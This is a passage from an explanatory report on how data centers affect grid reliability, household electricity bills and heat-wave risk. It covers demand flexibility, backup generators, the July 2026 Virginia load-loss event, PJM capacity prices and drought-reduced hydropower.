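If 100 requests arrive each second, the small models receive 20 of them (s = 20%), and another 60 are flexible and could go to either the small or the large models (x = 60%). If the small models can handle only 50 requests a second, they have room for 30 of the flexible ones, so f can't exceed one half. The other 30 still go to the large models.

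The researchers checked their calculations on four types of chip, using models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size. Their predictions of how much power use could change were off by about 2.8% on average.

The main result comes from a simulation of a data center with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips handling a week of recorded requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The data center could reduce its power use by an average of up to 1.19 MW, or 16%, when requests could go to either size of model. In a simulated four-hour event, it made 90% of the target reduction in about 10 seconds.

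The 16% saving is closer to an upper limit than a typical result, because some requests need the large model. The study also relies on other researchers' methods for deciding which questions a small model can answer well. Still, the result weakens the common assumption that user-facing services can't reduce their demand. If a 100 MW site could match the simulation, it would free 16 MW, enough for about 4,000 homes with air conditioning on.

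### Cooling on the hottest days

Cooling can account for as much as 40% of a data center's energy use, according to Takci and colleagues. It is harder to cut than it looks because it needs the most electricity on the days when the grid has the least to spare. A chiller moves heat from the server room to the outdoors, which takes more electricity when the outdoor air is hot.

The Cardiff University model assumes an outdoor temperature of 22°C (72°F), at which a chiller removes 5 kW of heat for each kilowatt of electricity it uses, so the chiller needs 200 kW to cool 1,000 kW of servers. If a heat wave lowered that ratio to 3.5, the chiller would need about 286 kW to cool the same servers. Some sites save electricity by evaporating water instead, which is harder to justify in a drought.

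An operator can save electricity by letting the room warm up a little, but not for long. With the heat capacities in the model, servers running at full power would warm the room and equipment by roughly 1.5°C a minute if cooling stopped completely. The temperature of the air entering the servers can vary by only 4.5°C in the model, so it would reach the limit in about three minutes. Reducing cooling by only a tenth would extend this to half an hour but save less than 2% of the site's electricity.

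Stored cold water lasts longer. The model's tank can provide 300 kW of cooling for about three hours, but this saves only 60 kW of electricity because chillers are efficient. The site must later use power to recool the tank.

### Batteries and generators over several days

Most data centers have batteries to keep the servers on until the generators start. Takci and colleagues report that many sites already use these batteries to help steady the grid. In their model, a site can use half of a 600 kilowatt-hour battery and must keep the rest in reserve. After losses, that half would run 1,000 kilowatts of servers for about 17 minutes. This is long enough to help after a power plant fails, but too short to cover a shortage that lasts all evening.

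Generators can meet a site's whole demand for days. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 100 MW data center would burn about 7,000 gallons an hour. At $4 a gallon, the fuel would cost $280 per megawatt-hour. That is less than the $660 per megawatt-hour the site could save in capacity charges if PJM curtailed it for 180 hours a year.

Fuel for 48 hours would cover six evenings of seven and a half hours each, or two days if the site had to leave the grid completely. To stay off the grid longer, the site would need about 20 tanker loads a day, at a time when hospitals and other sites might also be requesting deliveries.

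Some generators will break down. Suppose a 100 MW site needs forty 2.5 MW generators, and each has a 5% chance of failing during a heat wave. With no spares, there is an 87% chance that at least one fails. Four spares would reduce the chance of a shortfall to about 7% if the failures were unrelated. The real risk could be higher, because extreme heat or contaminated fuel can disable several generators at once.

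A data center may use up the hours its permit allows for backup generators before it runs out of fuel. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long let emergency engines run without a time limit when a site loses grid power. Otherwise it has allowed them 100 hours a year, mainly for testing and maintenance, and owners could use up to 50 of those hours for certain other purposes. PJM called on demand response on nine days by mid-October 2026. A site that ran its generators for seven and a half hours on each of those days would have used about 68 hours. An owner that wants to offer demand response regularly may therefore need a different permit and cleaner engines, although a federal emergency order can lift the limits for a few days.

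### Diesel exhaust near homes

Diesel exhaust contains fine particles that people breathe deep into their lungs. It also contains nitrogen oxides, which react with other pollutants in sunlight to form ozone. Both the particles and the ozone can trigger asthma attacks and worsen heart and lung disease. On hot, still days, more ozone forms and exhaust disperses slowly, so a heat wave is one of the worst times to run diesel engines near homes.

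How much a generator pollutes depends heavily on its engine. The federal Tier 2 standard, which many emergency generators meet, allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined per kilowatt-hour, and 0.2 grams of particles. For large generators, the stricter Tier 4 standard allows 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides and 0.03 grams of particles.

| 100 MW site running for 7.5 hours | Tier 2 limit | Tier 4 limit |
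|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides (Tier 2 figure includes unburned fuel) | 4,800 kg | About 500 kg |
| Particles | 150 kg | About 23 kg |

These are the highest emissions the standards would allow, and actual emissions could be lower. But generators release exhaust much closer to the ground than a power plant with a tall stack does. In mid-July, wildfire smoke had already reached PJM's territory, and calling on diesel generators would have added to the pollution.

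Running data centers' diesel engines for one evening is easier to defend if it keeps air conditioners on in thousands of homes. A routine program is harder to defend, because people nearby breathe the exhaust every time while the whole region benefits. Cleaner engines or larger batteries would reduce this conflict, but someone has to pay for them before the heat wave starts.

### The morning of July 22, 2026

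At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, part of a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia pulled loose from its fitting. Badly tightened bolts had apparently made the fitting overheat, according to preliminary findings in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). Dominion's protective equipment switched the line off within a twentieth of a second, then automatically tried several times to switch it back on. Utilities often do this because many faults clear by themselves.

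Each attempt disturbed the voltage, and within half a minute data centers had switched 2,970 MW of demand to their batteries and generators. With less current flowing, voltage on the grid rose, and about a minute later data centers switched another 1,099 MW in response to the high voltage. No grid operator had asked them to switch, and Dominion's protective equipment had worked as designed.

PJM later put the total drop in demand at about 3,800 MW, up from about 3,000 MW in early reports. The two drops add up to slightly more than 3,800 MW, possibly because some demand had returned before the second one. Dominion's area lost about 22% of its demand. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that sensors as far away as Chicago registered the disturbance.

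Frequency on PJM's grid rose to 60.092 cycles a second. Surplus power flowed into neighboring grids, and PJM's exports rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in half a minute. Operators told power plants to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that reliability standards allow. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM said the event had no significant effect on reliability, but it was the largest of its kind that PJM had seen.

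### Why a sudden fall in demand is dangerous

A power plant can't reduce its output the instant customers stop using electricity. The surplus energy briefly speeds up the spinning generators, and the grid's frequency rises. NS Energy reports that NERC pointed out that planners have historically prepared for large losses of generation, not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale.

Voltage can be the more urgent problem. Grids use capacitor banks to keep voltage up when lines are carrying a lot of power. If much of the demand disappears, the capacitor banks push voltage too high, which can damage equipment and cause more customers to disconnect. On July 22, several capacitor banks switched off, and Dominion connected two reactors, which lower voltage.

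PJM was supplying about 100,000 MW when this happened, so it had many plants that could reduce their output. The same drop in demand would be harder to handle on a mild night, when fewer plants are running and more of them are already near their minimum output.

A sudden loss of demand wouldn't help much in a shortage either. If data centers had cut 3,800 MW of demand without warning on the evening of July 2, PJM would have had more power than it needed for a few minutes. It would have had to reduce output from power plants, then supply the 3,800 MW again when the data centers returned to the grid half an hour later. PJM needs to know when a reduction will start and how long it will last.

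Data centers can safely switch from the grid to generators if operators stagger the switches. If ten sites each moved 100 MW to generators, one minute apart, they would free 1,000 MW in about ten minutes, within the fifteen minutes PJM allows, and the grid would lose no more than 100 MW of demand at a time. The sites would also need to return in stages, because 1,000 MW of demand coming back at once could cause another emergency.

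### The warning from 2024

Something similar had happened in Virginia two years earlier.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line | A fitting on a 230-kilovolt line |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency, in cycles a second | 60.047 | 60.092 |
| When demand returned | After hours, for most of it | Within 30 minutes |

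NERC's *Incident Review* of the 2024 event warned planners that many data centers could disconnect together even when a utility clears a fault normally. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, attributes the disconnections to a mismatch between two automatic systems. The utility's automatic attempts to restore the line caused six faults in 82 seconds. Equipment at some data centers counted voltage dips and typically disconnected the site after three in one minute. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected on the third dip and stayed off until workers reconnected it by hand.

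Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this setting "3 strikes you're out". It makes sense for one building, whose owner would rather use a generator than risk damage to its servers. When many buildings have the same setting, one broken power line can make them all disconnect from the grid at once. PJM lost another 1,500 MW of data center demand this way in February 2025.

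Savalia argues that the industry can't sell flexibility to grid operators while its sites keep dropping off the grid without being asked. As an Amazon engineer, Savalia has an interest in how regulators write the rules, but is also criticizing the industry's own practice. A data center would disconnect on request using the same switches and batteries that caused the uncontrolled loss, so better settings could help with both problems.

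Staying connected during a voltage disturbance exposes a data center's equipment to more of the disturbance. Some sites may need only new settings to stay connected, but others would need different hardware that could take years to install. Savalia says part of the existing fleet can't stay connected.

### The rules NERC and PJM have proposed

Engineers call the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance "ride-through". PJM pointed out that wind and solar farms once had the same weakness in ride-through as data centers, and eventually came under mandatory standards. NERC's standards had not applied to data centers, but on July 16, six days before the Virginia event, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file standards for them by the end of the year.

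NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An earlier draft would have covered some sites as small as 20 MW.

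In August, NERC (2026) published drafts of three new standards. One covers connecting and studying data centers, another covers the information they share with grid operators, and the third covers coordinating protective equipment and recording disturbances. Utilities would learn how a data center's equipment is likely to react to a fault, which they often don't know now.

This first set leaves out a minimum standard for ride-through, the rule that would most directly prevent another July 22. NERC (2026) said it omitted technical details that were still changing or might need to differ between regions. Wharton expected a ride-through requirement in 2027. Waiting may produce a better standard, but developers are opening large data centers in the meantime.

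PJM wants to move sooner. In September, David Souder of PJM called the sudden disconnections "unsustainable," and PJM (2026) proposed that large computing sites stay connected through faults that utilities clear normally. The proposal set voltage and frequency limits and, according to the slides (PJM, 2026), covered how a site's demand should recover after a fault. Without a recovery rule, a data center could stay connected but draw so little power that the grid had a surplus.

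Existing sites are the hardest part, because they caused the July event. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) covered older sites that grew to 50 MW or made other major changes on or after November 1, 2026. It put projects that had begun a connection study or signed an agreement by then into a separate transition group. PJM also planned to work with owners of existing data centers to change their settings. Until those settings change, a single broken line in northern Virginia could cause another sudden loss of thousands of megawatts.

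## What outages and higher bills cost households in extreme heat

A household can lose its cooling in a heat wave because of a blackout, because the utility has disconnected the home over an unpaid bill, or because the family can't afford to run the air conditioner. Data centers can contribute to blackouts by adding to demand, and to disconnections and unaffordable cooling by raising electricity prices. The debate over who should lose power first is almost entirely about blackouts.

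### Simulated blackouts in three cities

The most detailed estimate of the danger comes from Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*. They simulated a five-day heat wave in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, with and without a citywide blackout. In the blackout, every home lost power for 48 hours. Power returned over the next 72 hours, starting with the homes nearest substations.

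The researchers used weather from real heat waves between 1994 and 2006. One model estimated outdoor temperatures for each square kilometer, and another estimated how hot different types of houses and apartments would get inside. The researchers assigned these homes simulated residents whose ages and incomes matched each city's population, then calculated each person's heat exposure hour by hour. In the simulated blackout, everyone stayed home and opened the windows whenever that would cool the rooms.

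| | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with central air conditioning | 94% | 53% | 99% |
| Highest outdoor temperature | 36°C (97°F) | 35°C (95°F) | 45°C (113°F) |
| Average rise in the temperature people experienced | 2.2°C | 1.6°C | 6.4°C |
| Heat deaths per 100,000 people, grid working | 0.5 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Heat deaths per 100,000 people, blackout | 1.4 | 31 | 917 |
| Total heat deaths, blackout | 6 | 221 | About 13,250 |

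Estimated emergency room visits for heat illness rose from 76 to about 12,500 in Atlanta and from 260 to more than 800,000 in Phoenix, which has fewer than 3,000 emergency department beds. Detroit had no comparable estimate.

Detroit's death rate with the grid working was about ten times Atlanta's during a blackout, because many Detroit homes have no air conditioning. A rule that kept every household connected would not protect people in those homes from the heat. Phoenix is more vulnerable to outages, because almost everyone there depends on air conditioning and few homes are safe without it.

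### How far to trust the Phoenix estimate

The paper's text gives the increase in Phoenix's death rate as about 700%, but its own figures show a rate about 700 *times* as high. Much of that increase is due to the method.

Researchers have good records of how deaths rise with outdoor temperature, but not with indoor temperature. Stone and colleagues therefore converted each person's indoor heat during the blackout into an equivalent outdoor temperature, based on how the two normally move together. Air-conditioned homes normally warm very little as it gets hotter outside, so a moderate rise indoors can convert into a very large one outdoors. If the temperature people experience normally rises by 0.2°C for each extra degree outside, the 6.4°C rise in Phoenix counts as 32°C of extra outdoor heat.

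The estimate of 917 deaths per 100,000 people is a poor guide to how many people would die. It is based on Phoenix records, in which deaths were only 21% higher at 40.6°C than at 33.3°C, and it extends that relationship to temperatures far higher than any for which a city has death records.

As a check, Stone and colleagues point to homeless people in the Phoenix area, who died of heat at a rate of about 1,580 per 100,000 in 2021. But that rate covers a whole warm season, and these people may already have been in worse health.

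The simulation also leaves out most of what people would do to protect themselves and each other. It assumes that nobody drives to a cooler town or a relative's house, and that no city opens a cooling center with its own generator. On the other hand, it doesn't count the extra deaths that could follow if hospitals were overwhelmed. The study is good evidence that a long blackout would be far more dangerous in Phoenix than in Atlanta, but much weaker evidence of the exact toll.

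### An hour without power and two days without it

A grid operator that is short of power for an evening would normally rotate outages of about an hour. A house takes time to heat up, which a simple formula can show:

indoor temperature = outdoor − (outdoor − starting) × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the number of hours without cooling, and τ measures how slowly the house warms. Suppose the power fails when it is 24°C (75°F) inside, and the temperature outside stays at 37°C (99°F). With τ at 12 hours, the house reaches 25°C after one hour, 32°C after 12 hours and almost 37°C after two days. A poorly insulated house with τ at 4 hours reaches about 27°C after one hour and 36°C after 12. Sunlight through the windows would speed up the warming.

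Most people can tolerate an hour without power, but it can endanger someone who relies on an oxygen machine without a battery. Rotating outages also leave other neighborhoods with power, so people have somewhere to go. In a citywide blackout, people may have nowhere to go, and pumps, elevators and traffic lights can also fail.

The case for cutting power to data centers first is therefore weaker in a brief shortage than in one like Texas's in 2021, when the same homes went without electricity for days.

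### Deaths in real outages

The Texas health department attributed 246 deaths to the February 2021 storm, about two thirds of them to extreme cold. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning, in vehicle crashes or in fires. BuzzFeed News estimated that about 700 more people died in the state than expected for that time of year, with a range of 426 to 978. This higher estimate can include people whose heart or lung disease worsened in the cold and whose death certificates didn't mention the storm. Neither number separates deaths caused by the outages from deaths the storm would have caused anyway.

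The blackout of August 2003 is a better guide to the risks of summer outages. G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where deaths from disease rose by 25% and accidental deaths more than doubled. In a city of about 8 million, that is roughly 1.1 extra deaths per 100,000 people, close to the 0.9 in Stone and colleagues' simulation of Atlanta. The outage lasted only about a day, in weather that was hot but not extreme.

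In September 2017, Hurricane Irma knocked out the air conditioning at a nursing home in Hollywood, Florida. Residents began dying on the third day, and authorities eventually attributed 12 deaths to the heat. The building still had electricity for other uses and a hospital was nearby, but the residents were too frail to leave on their own.

Older people, small children, people with chronic illnesses and people with little money face the most danger from heat. The *Summer Residential Cooling Outlook* (2026) from NEADA, the association of state officials who run energy aid programs, reports that nearly 20% of very low-income households have no cooling equipment. Heat already kills about 2,000 Americans in a typical year, by federal estimates, and most of these deaths do not happen during blackouts.

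### What an interruption is worth

Economists compare these losses using the value of lost load, an estimate in dollars per megawatt-hour of what an interruption costs a customer. They often get it by asking people what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by adding up a business's lost output. The total cost of an outage is then

cost = value of lost load × megawatts cut × hours

Suppose a house is using 4 kilowatts and its owners would pay $20 to keep the power on for an hour. They value 4 kilowatt-hours at $20, or $5,000 per megawatt-hour. A poorer family in an identical house might be able to spare only $2.

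A data center with working generators loses little more than the cost of running them. Diesel costs about $280 per megawatt-hour, and $400 is a reasonable guess for the total once wear and the risk of a breakdown are included. A data center without generators that rents out 700 AI chips per megawatt, at $2.50 an hour per chip, would lose $1,750 per megawatt-hour. The last column applies these values to a shortfall of 1,000 MW for four hours.

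| Customer | Value of lost load, per MWh | Cost of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Data center with working generators | $400 | $1.6 million |
| Household that can spare $2 an hour | $500 | $2 million |
| Data center without generators | $1,750 | $7 million |
| Household that would pay $20 an hour | $5,000 | $20 million |

These numbers are illustrative. A data center that processes bank payments could lose far more than one that rents out chips, and would then rank above both households.

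An operator minimizing total cost would first cut power to the data center that has generators, which is also what supporters of a curtail-first rule want. Next it would black out the poorer household to keep the other data center's chips running, because that household can pay less for cooling, even though both households need it equally.

Defenders of the ranking reply that the data center could compensate the people who lose power. If it paid the poorer households $4 million, they would receive $2 million more than they lost, and the data center would still save $3 million. That would be a fair trade if the households knew the risk and agreed. But in a rotating outage, nobody asks or pays them, so only the data center gains.

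Critics also object that what a person would pay for an hour of cooling is a poor measure of the risk of dying without it. One alternative is to value every life equally. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, the extra deaths in Stone and colleagues' simulation would alone cost about $940 per megawatt-hour in Atlanta, $17,000 in Detroit and $950,000 in Phoenix, even if every home had been without power for all five days. These figures assume 2.5 people and an average use of 2 kilowatts per home.

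The Phoenix estimate is as uncertain as the simulation behind it. But even if the simulation overstated the deaths a hundredfold, the cost would still be about $9,500 per megawatt-hour, five times the loss at the data center without generators. In an outage lasting days in a very hot city, each megawatt-hour lost therefore does far more harm to households than to the data center. In a one-hour outage in Atlanta, the risk of death is much smaller, and either could suffer the greater harm.

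### Losing power without a blackout

Whether a household can stay cool on ordinary summer days also depends partly on price. NEADA projected that the average US household would spend $792 on electricity from June through September 2026, up 10.5% from $717 the year before. That spending has risen 39% since 2020, or 7% to 9% after inflation. NEADA is asking Congress for more energy aid, so it has a reason to stress the increase, but it also reports the smaller inflation-adjusted figure.

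The lowest-income families spend nearly 10% of their income on energy, about four times the average share, so some leave the air conditioner off. Researchers call this energy poverty. The federal household energy survey measures a similar problem, energy insecurity. The National Consumer Law Center's *Energy Insecurity on the Rise* (2026) lists the survey's signs of it: going without other necessities to pay for energy, keeping the home at an unhealthy temperature, receiving a disconnection notice, or being unable to use heating or cooling equipment. At least half of Black, Hispanic and Native American households reported energy insecurity in 2024, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2026).

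Utilities disconnected homes' electricity for nonpayment 13.4 million times in 2024, according to a new federal survey in EIA's *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026). That is about nine disconnections for every 100 customers, although some homes lost power more than once. July had the fewest disconnections, 967,012, but that was only about 13% below the monthly average.

The survey counts disconnections but doesn't record how long they last. Truthout's *27 States Let Utilities Shut Off Electricity for Nonpayment During Heat Waves* reports that some families got their power back within hours, while others went without it for days or weeks. If the July disconnections lasted one day on average, households lost about 23 million hours of service that month. They would lose about one million hours if utilities rotated outages to cover a 1,000 MW shortfall for four hours.

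Some of the disconnected homes were surely empty or in places that weren't hot. Still, disconnections for nonpayment probably leave far more American homes without power in a typical July than load shedding does. PJM shed no load during the July 2026 heat waves.

### Limits on summer shutoffs

In September 2018, an Arizona utility cut off power to 72-year-old Stephanie Pullman when she was $51 short on her bill. The temperature that day was above 100°F, and she died in her home from causes that included the heat. Arizona regulators then stopped summer disconnections.

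NEADA counts 19 states and Washington, D.C., with some form of protection against summer utility shutoffs, while the Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws to Prevent Utility Shutoffs During Extreme Heat* (2026) reports that half of all states have it. The two groups probably define protection differently. Most of the rules apply only above a certain temperature or during an official heat emergency.

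A rule like that does not help a family that was disconnected on a mild day in May and still has no power in July. NCLC (2026) therefore recommends that states ban shutoffs for the whole summer and let customers who are already disconnected get their service back.

Some evidence suggests that these bans work. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, found that disconnections peaked in August in several states it classed as having no heat protections, including Oklahoma and Florida, but stayed low in Arizona. However, utilities vary so much that simply comparing states can mislead. One Oklahoma utility reported 58 disconnections per 100 customers in 2024, according to the Energy and Policy Institute's *New Nationwide Data Reveals Utility Specific Disconnection Information*.

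Households still owe the money after a ban on summer disconnections ends. Disconnections nationwide were highest in October, at 1.5 million, which may partly reflect utilities catching up after the summer. NEADA expects households to owe utilities about $23 billion by the end of 2026. If they never pay, other customers usually cover some of the loss. But delaying a disconnection from July to October helps even if the family still can't pay, because it is less likely to kill someone in October.

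### PJM's capacity prices

PJM's capacity auctions show the clearest link between data centers and household bills. PJM pays for capacity in dollars per megawatt for each day of the delivery year. Its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists the prices and total costs. The data center figures come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Cost attributed to data centers |
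|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (64%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (price cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The ninefold jump in the capacity price in 2025/26 looks less extreme over a longer period because the 2024/25 price was unusually low. The latest price is about twice the 2018/19 price of $164.77.

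The monitor estimates that data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total cost of the last four auctions, Utility Dive reported. In the latest auction, they account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost, or 38%. Carrier Management (2026) reported that they increased the cost by more than 60%, which is also correct because $6.3 billion is 62% of the $10.1 billion that would remain without them.

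For households, Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey (2026), in *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?*, estimated the effect of the 2026/27 price. They assumed that a home uses 880 kilowatt-hours a month and that its average use is 40% of its peak. Then

$329 ÷ 24 hours ÷ 0.4 ≈ $34 per megawatt-hour

and 0.88 megawatt-hours cost about $30 a month. At the 2024/25 price, the same home would have paid less than $3. If the monitor's 45% is right, data centers account for about $13.50 of the monthly charge, or $54 over four summer months. Some households pay less than this, because their utilities own power plants or bought capacity earlier under contract.

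### Whether data centers or market rules raised the price

The monitor estimates the effect of data centers by recalculating each auction without their demand and comparing the total costs. A small change in demand can have a large effect because PJM pays every supplier the same price. Suppose a grid needs 100,000 MW and the price is $100 per MW-day. Data centers then add 5,000 MW, and the price rises to $250 because little spare supply is left. The yearly cost rises from about $3.7 billion to $9.6 billion. Removing the data centers, which make up less than 5% of the demand, would cut the cost by 62%.

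Another 5,000 MW of cheap supply could also have kept the price near $100, so the same increase could be attributed to whatever kept that supply out. PJM did not require wind, solar and storage owners to offer their capacity in the 2025/26 auction, which the monitor found added $4.1 billion to the cost, Utility Dive reported. The monitor also found that leaving out certain power plants near Baltimore that PJM was already paying to stay open added $4.3 billion. It warns against adding these effects to the $9.3 billion for data centers because each depends on the others. The sum would be $17.7 billion, more than the whole auction cost.

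Mahesh and colleagues think PJM's market design is mainly to blame. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the data center industry, and wrote the report with a futures brokerage. They mainly object that PJM sets its demand curve from its own forecast, so customers can pay for data centers that never open. The monitor's results give this some support. Removing all data centers would have cut the cost of the 2025/26 auction by $9.3 billion, and removing only those not yet running would have cut it by $7.7 billion.

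They also point out that PJM changed how it rates power plants. The new method gave gas plants about 14,000 MW less credit, although no plant had closed because of it. In its reply to the monitor's report on the 2025/26 auction, PJM (2024) said that the price would have reached the cap across the whole region under changes the monitor had recommended less than a year earlier.

The other main argument for blaming PJM's capacity auction is a comparison with Texas, which has many new data centers but no capacity auction and no similar jump in prices. The comparison shows that data centers don't have to raise bills this much, but the auction may not explain the difference, because Texas also added solar farms and batteries much faster. Texans could also pay for a shortage later, on a few days when wholesale prices reach their cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour.

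New Jersey's utility regulator took a position between the two sides. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, called data centers the primary driver of the current risk to supply. They also found that PJM's auctions, which guarantee a price for only one year, no longer attract enough new power plants.

The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, wants data centers to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. This would keep their uncertain demand out of the auction that sets everyone else's price. It would protect households whether the main problem is data centers themselves or PJM's forecasts of them, as long as the data centers pay for new supply instead of buying up existing plants.

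For now, the price cap limits what households pay. PJM estimates that without it, the 2028/29 price would have been about $555 in most of the region, and the auction would have cost $13.3 billion more while adding only 77 MW of capacity. PJM based that estimate on the offers suppliers made, so it leaves out any plants they might have offered at a higher price. But developers would have had little time to build new plants, with less than two years between the auction and the delivery year.

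## Drought, hydropower and cooling water

PJM's emergencies in July 2026 eased each night as the air cooled and people used less electricity, but a drought can reduce the output of dams and some other power plants for weeks or months. It also leaves less water for cooling, and data centers that cool with less water usually need more electricity on the hottest afternoons.

### How drought reduces the power supply

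A dam's output depends on how much water passes through its turbines and how far that water falls:

power = efficiency × density of water × gravity × flow × height of fall

Drought reduces the flow of water through a hydropower plant and, as the reservoir drops, the height from which the water falls. Output is proportional to flow times height, so a 30% drop in flow and a 10% drop in height reduce output by 37% (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63).

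The Bureau of Reclamation (2026), which runs most of the dams on the Colorado River, reports that Lake Powell received 18% of its average inflow from April through July 2026. Hydropower output in the Southwest from April through August was 28% below its ten-year average, according to EIA's *Hydropower generation in the Southwest fell to record lows this summer* (2026). To keep Lake Powell high enough to generate power, dam managers released water from a reservoir upstream and held more back in Lake Powell. Holding back water leaves less for Lake Mead and Hoover Dam downstream.

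Hoover Dam could lose most of its output well before Lake Mead falls too low for the dam to generate any power. EIA gives 950 feet as the lowest level at which the dam can generate power, and the lake stood at 1,038 feet at the end of September. But 12 of the dam's 17 turbines are not designed to run below 1,035 feet, according to Walton (2026), in *Hoover Dam approaches hydropower cliff*. Straight Arrow News' *What does low water at the Hoover Dam mean for power* reports that the dam would lose about 70% of its current output below 1,035 feet.

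Drought can also limit coal, nuclear and many gas plants, which make steam to drive a turbine. Some cool the steam with river water, and their permits often limit how warm they may make the river. A 1,000 MW nuclear reactor gives off about 2,000 MW of waste heat, which would warm a river flowing at 500 cubic meters a second by about 1°C. If drought cut the flow to 150 cubic meters a second, the same heat would warm the river by about 3.2°C. If the river were already at 30°C and the limit were 32°C, the reactor would have to reduce its output by more than a third. In August 2007, the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down a reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama because the river was too warm.

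### Higher bills in the Southwest

Jordan Kern, an engineering professor at North Carolina State University, expects the loss of Colorado River hydropower to raise prices but not cause blackouts, according to Marketplace's *Drought leads to record low hydropower generation in the Southwest* (2026). That is plausible because hydropower supplies only about 4% of the Southwest's electricity. But this yearly share understates the dams' value because they can raise their output quickly after sunset, when solar farms stop producing.

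Some rural customers depend on the dams much more. Lincoln County in eastern Nevada could lose hydropower equal to 20% to 30% of its supply within 18 months, and replacement power could cost about four times as much. If all of a utility's power had cost the same and it replaced a quarter of it at four times the price, its power costs would rise by 75%.

EIA expects the Southwest's dams to produce 6.13 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, 24% less than average. The shortfall of 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours would run a data center that draws a steady 220 MW for a year, so a single large campus could add as much to the region's yearly electricity demand as the drought has cut from its supply.

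### Why a long shortage is different

On a hot evening, a grid may have enough fuel and water for the day but too few power plants to meet peak demand. In a long drought, a grid that depends on dams can run short of energy at all hours. A 1,000 MW shortfall amounts to 4,000 MWh if it lasts four hours and 504,000 MWh if it continues day and night for three weeks.

Batteries don't solve a power shortage caused by drought, because the grid has little surplus power to recharge them. Delaying computing works only if the work can wait until the rains return. A 100 MW data center running on diesel for three weeks would burn about 3.5 million gallons. If its permit allowed its generators to run for 100 hours a year, it would reach that limit on the fifth day.

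Data centers can still help by computing less or by moving work to a region with more water. The timing of the cut matters less than in a heat wave, because when a data center uses less power at 3 a.m., a dam can save water to generate electricity the next evening. Reservoirs also fall gradually, so officials usually have time to buy fuel, arrange imports and warn large customers.

### Sichuan in 2022

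Sichuan, a province in southwestern China, gets about 80% of its electricity from dams and normally exports a large surplus. In 2022, rainfall was 30% below the seasonal average in July and 60% below in August, according to BusinessLIVE's *Drought in Sichuan raises fears of power shortages across China* (2022). With temperatures above 40°C, Sichuan had to import electricity.

The dams' output fell to 440,000 megawatt-hours a day, less than half the normal level, Sixth Tone reported. The drop of more than 440,000 megawatt-hours each day was nearly as large as the entire three-week shortfall in the example above. Peak demand rose by 25% from the year before, to 65,000 MW, as people ran their air conditioners.

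Sichuan's provincial government chose to cut power to factories first, with an order to "leave power for the people" (Associated Press, 2022). Companies told investors that production would stop from August 15 to 20 (Caixin, *Sichuan Rations Electricity for Factories as Drought Curbs Supply*, 2022). The closures affected makers of solar equipment, metals, fertilizer, semiconductors, cars and batteries, and disrupted supplies to Toyota, Apple and Tesla.

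Closing factories did not fully protect households. After shutting them for six days, the authorities also restricted household electricity use, according to Climate Home News' *Factories shut down as heatwave hits hydropower in China’s Sichuan province*. Ma and Liao (2022) reported in *China’s Sichuan Province Rations Power as Record Heat, Drought Halves Hydropower Output* that the power company in the city of Dazhou extended its rationing from two and a half hours a day to three. BOFIT's *Drought leads to hydropower production issues* (2022) also describes limits on electricity use in offices and shopping centers.

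Sichuan is the clearest recent example of a government putting households ahead of industry in a power shortage. Households probably lost less power than they would have if the factories had stayed open, but nobody can observe that alternative. The case also shows that even when a rule cuts one group of customers first, others have to cut back too if the grid loses more power than that group uses.

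S&P Global (2023) reported that a longer drought in neighboring Yunnan led officials to ration power to aluminum smelters. Like a data center, a smelter draws a lot of power day and night, so reducing its output saves energy at every hour.

During the Sichuan shortage, S&P Global's *Sichuan drought jeopardizes hydropower in China's decarbonization roadmap* (2022) argued that China needed more transmission, generation and storage. China has since approved many new coal plants, and since January 2024 it has paid coal plants for being available as well as for the electricity they sell. A new high-voltage line between Sichuan and Chongqing opened at the end of 2024. It will help most when only one of the two is short of power, but in 2022 the same drought and heat hit both.

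### Measuring a data center's electricity and water

Engineers describe a data center's efficiency with two ratios, and lower is better for both:

power usage effectiveness (PUE) = all the electricity the site uses ÷ the electricity its computers use

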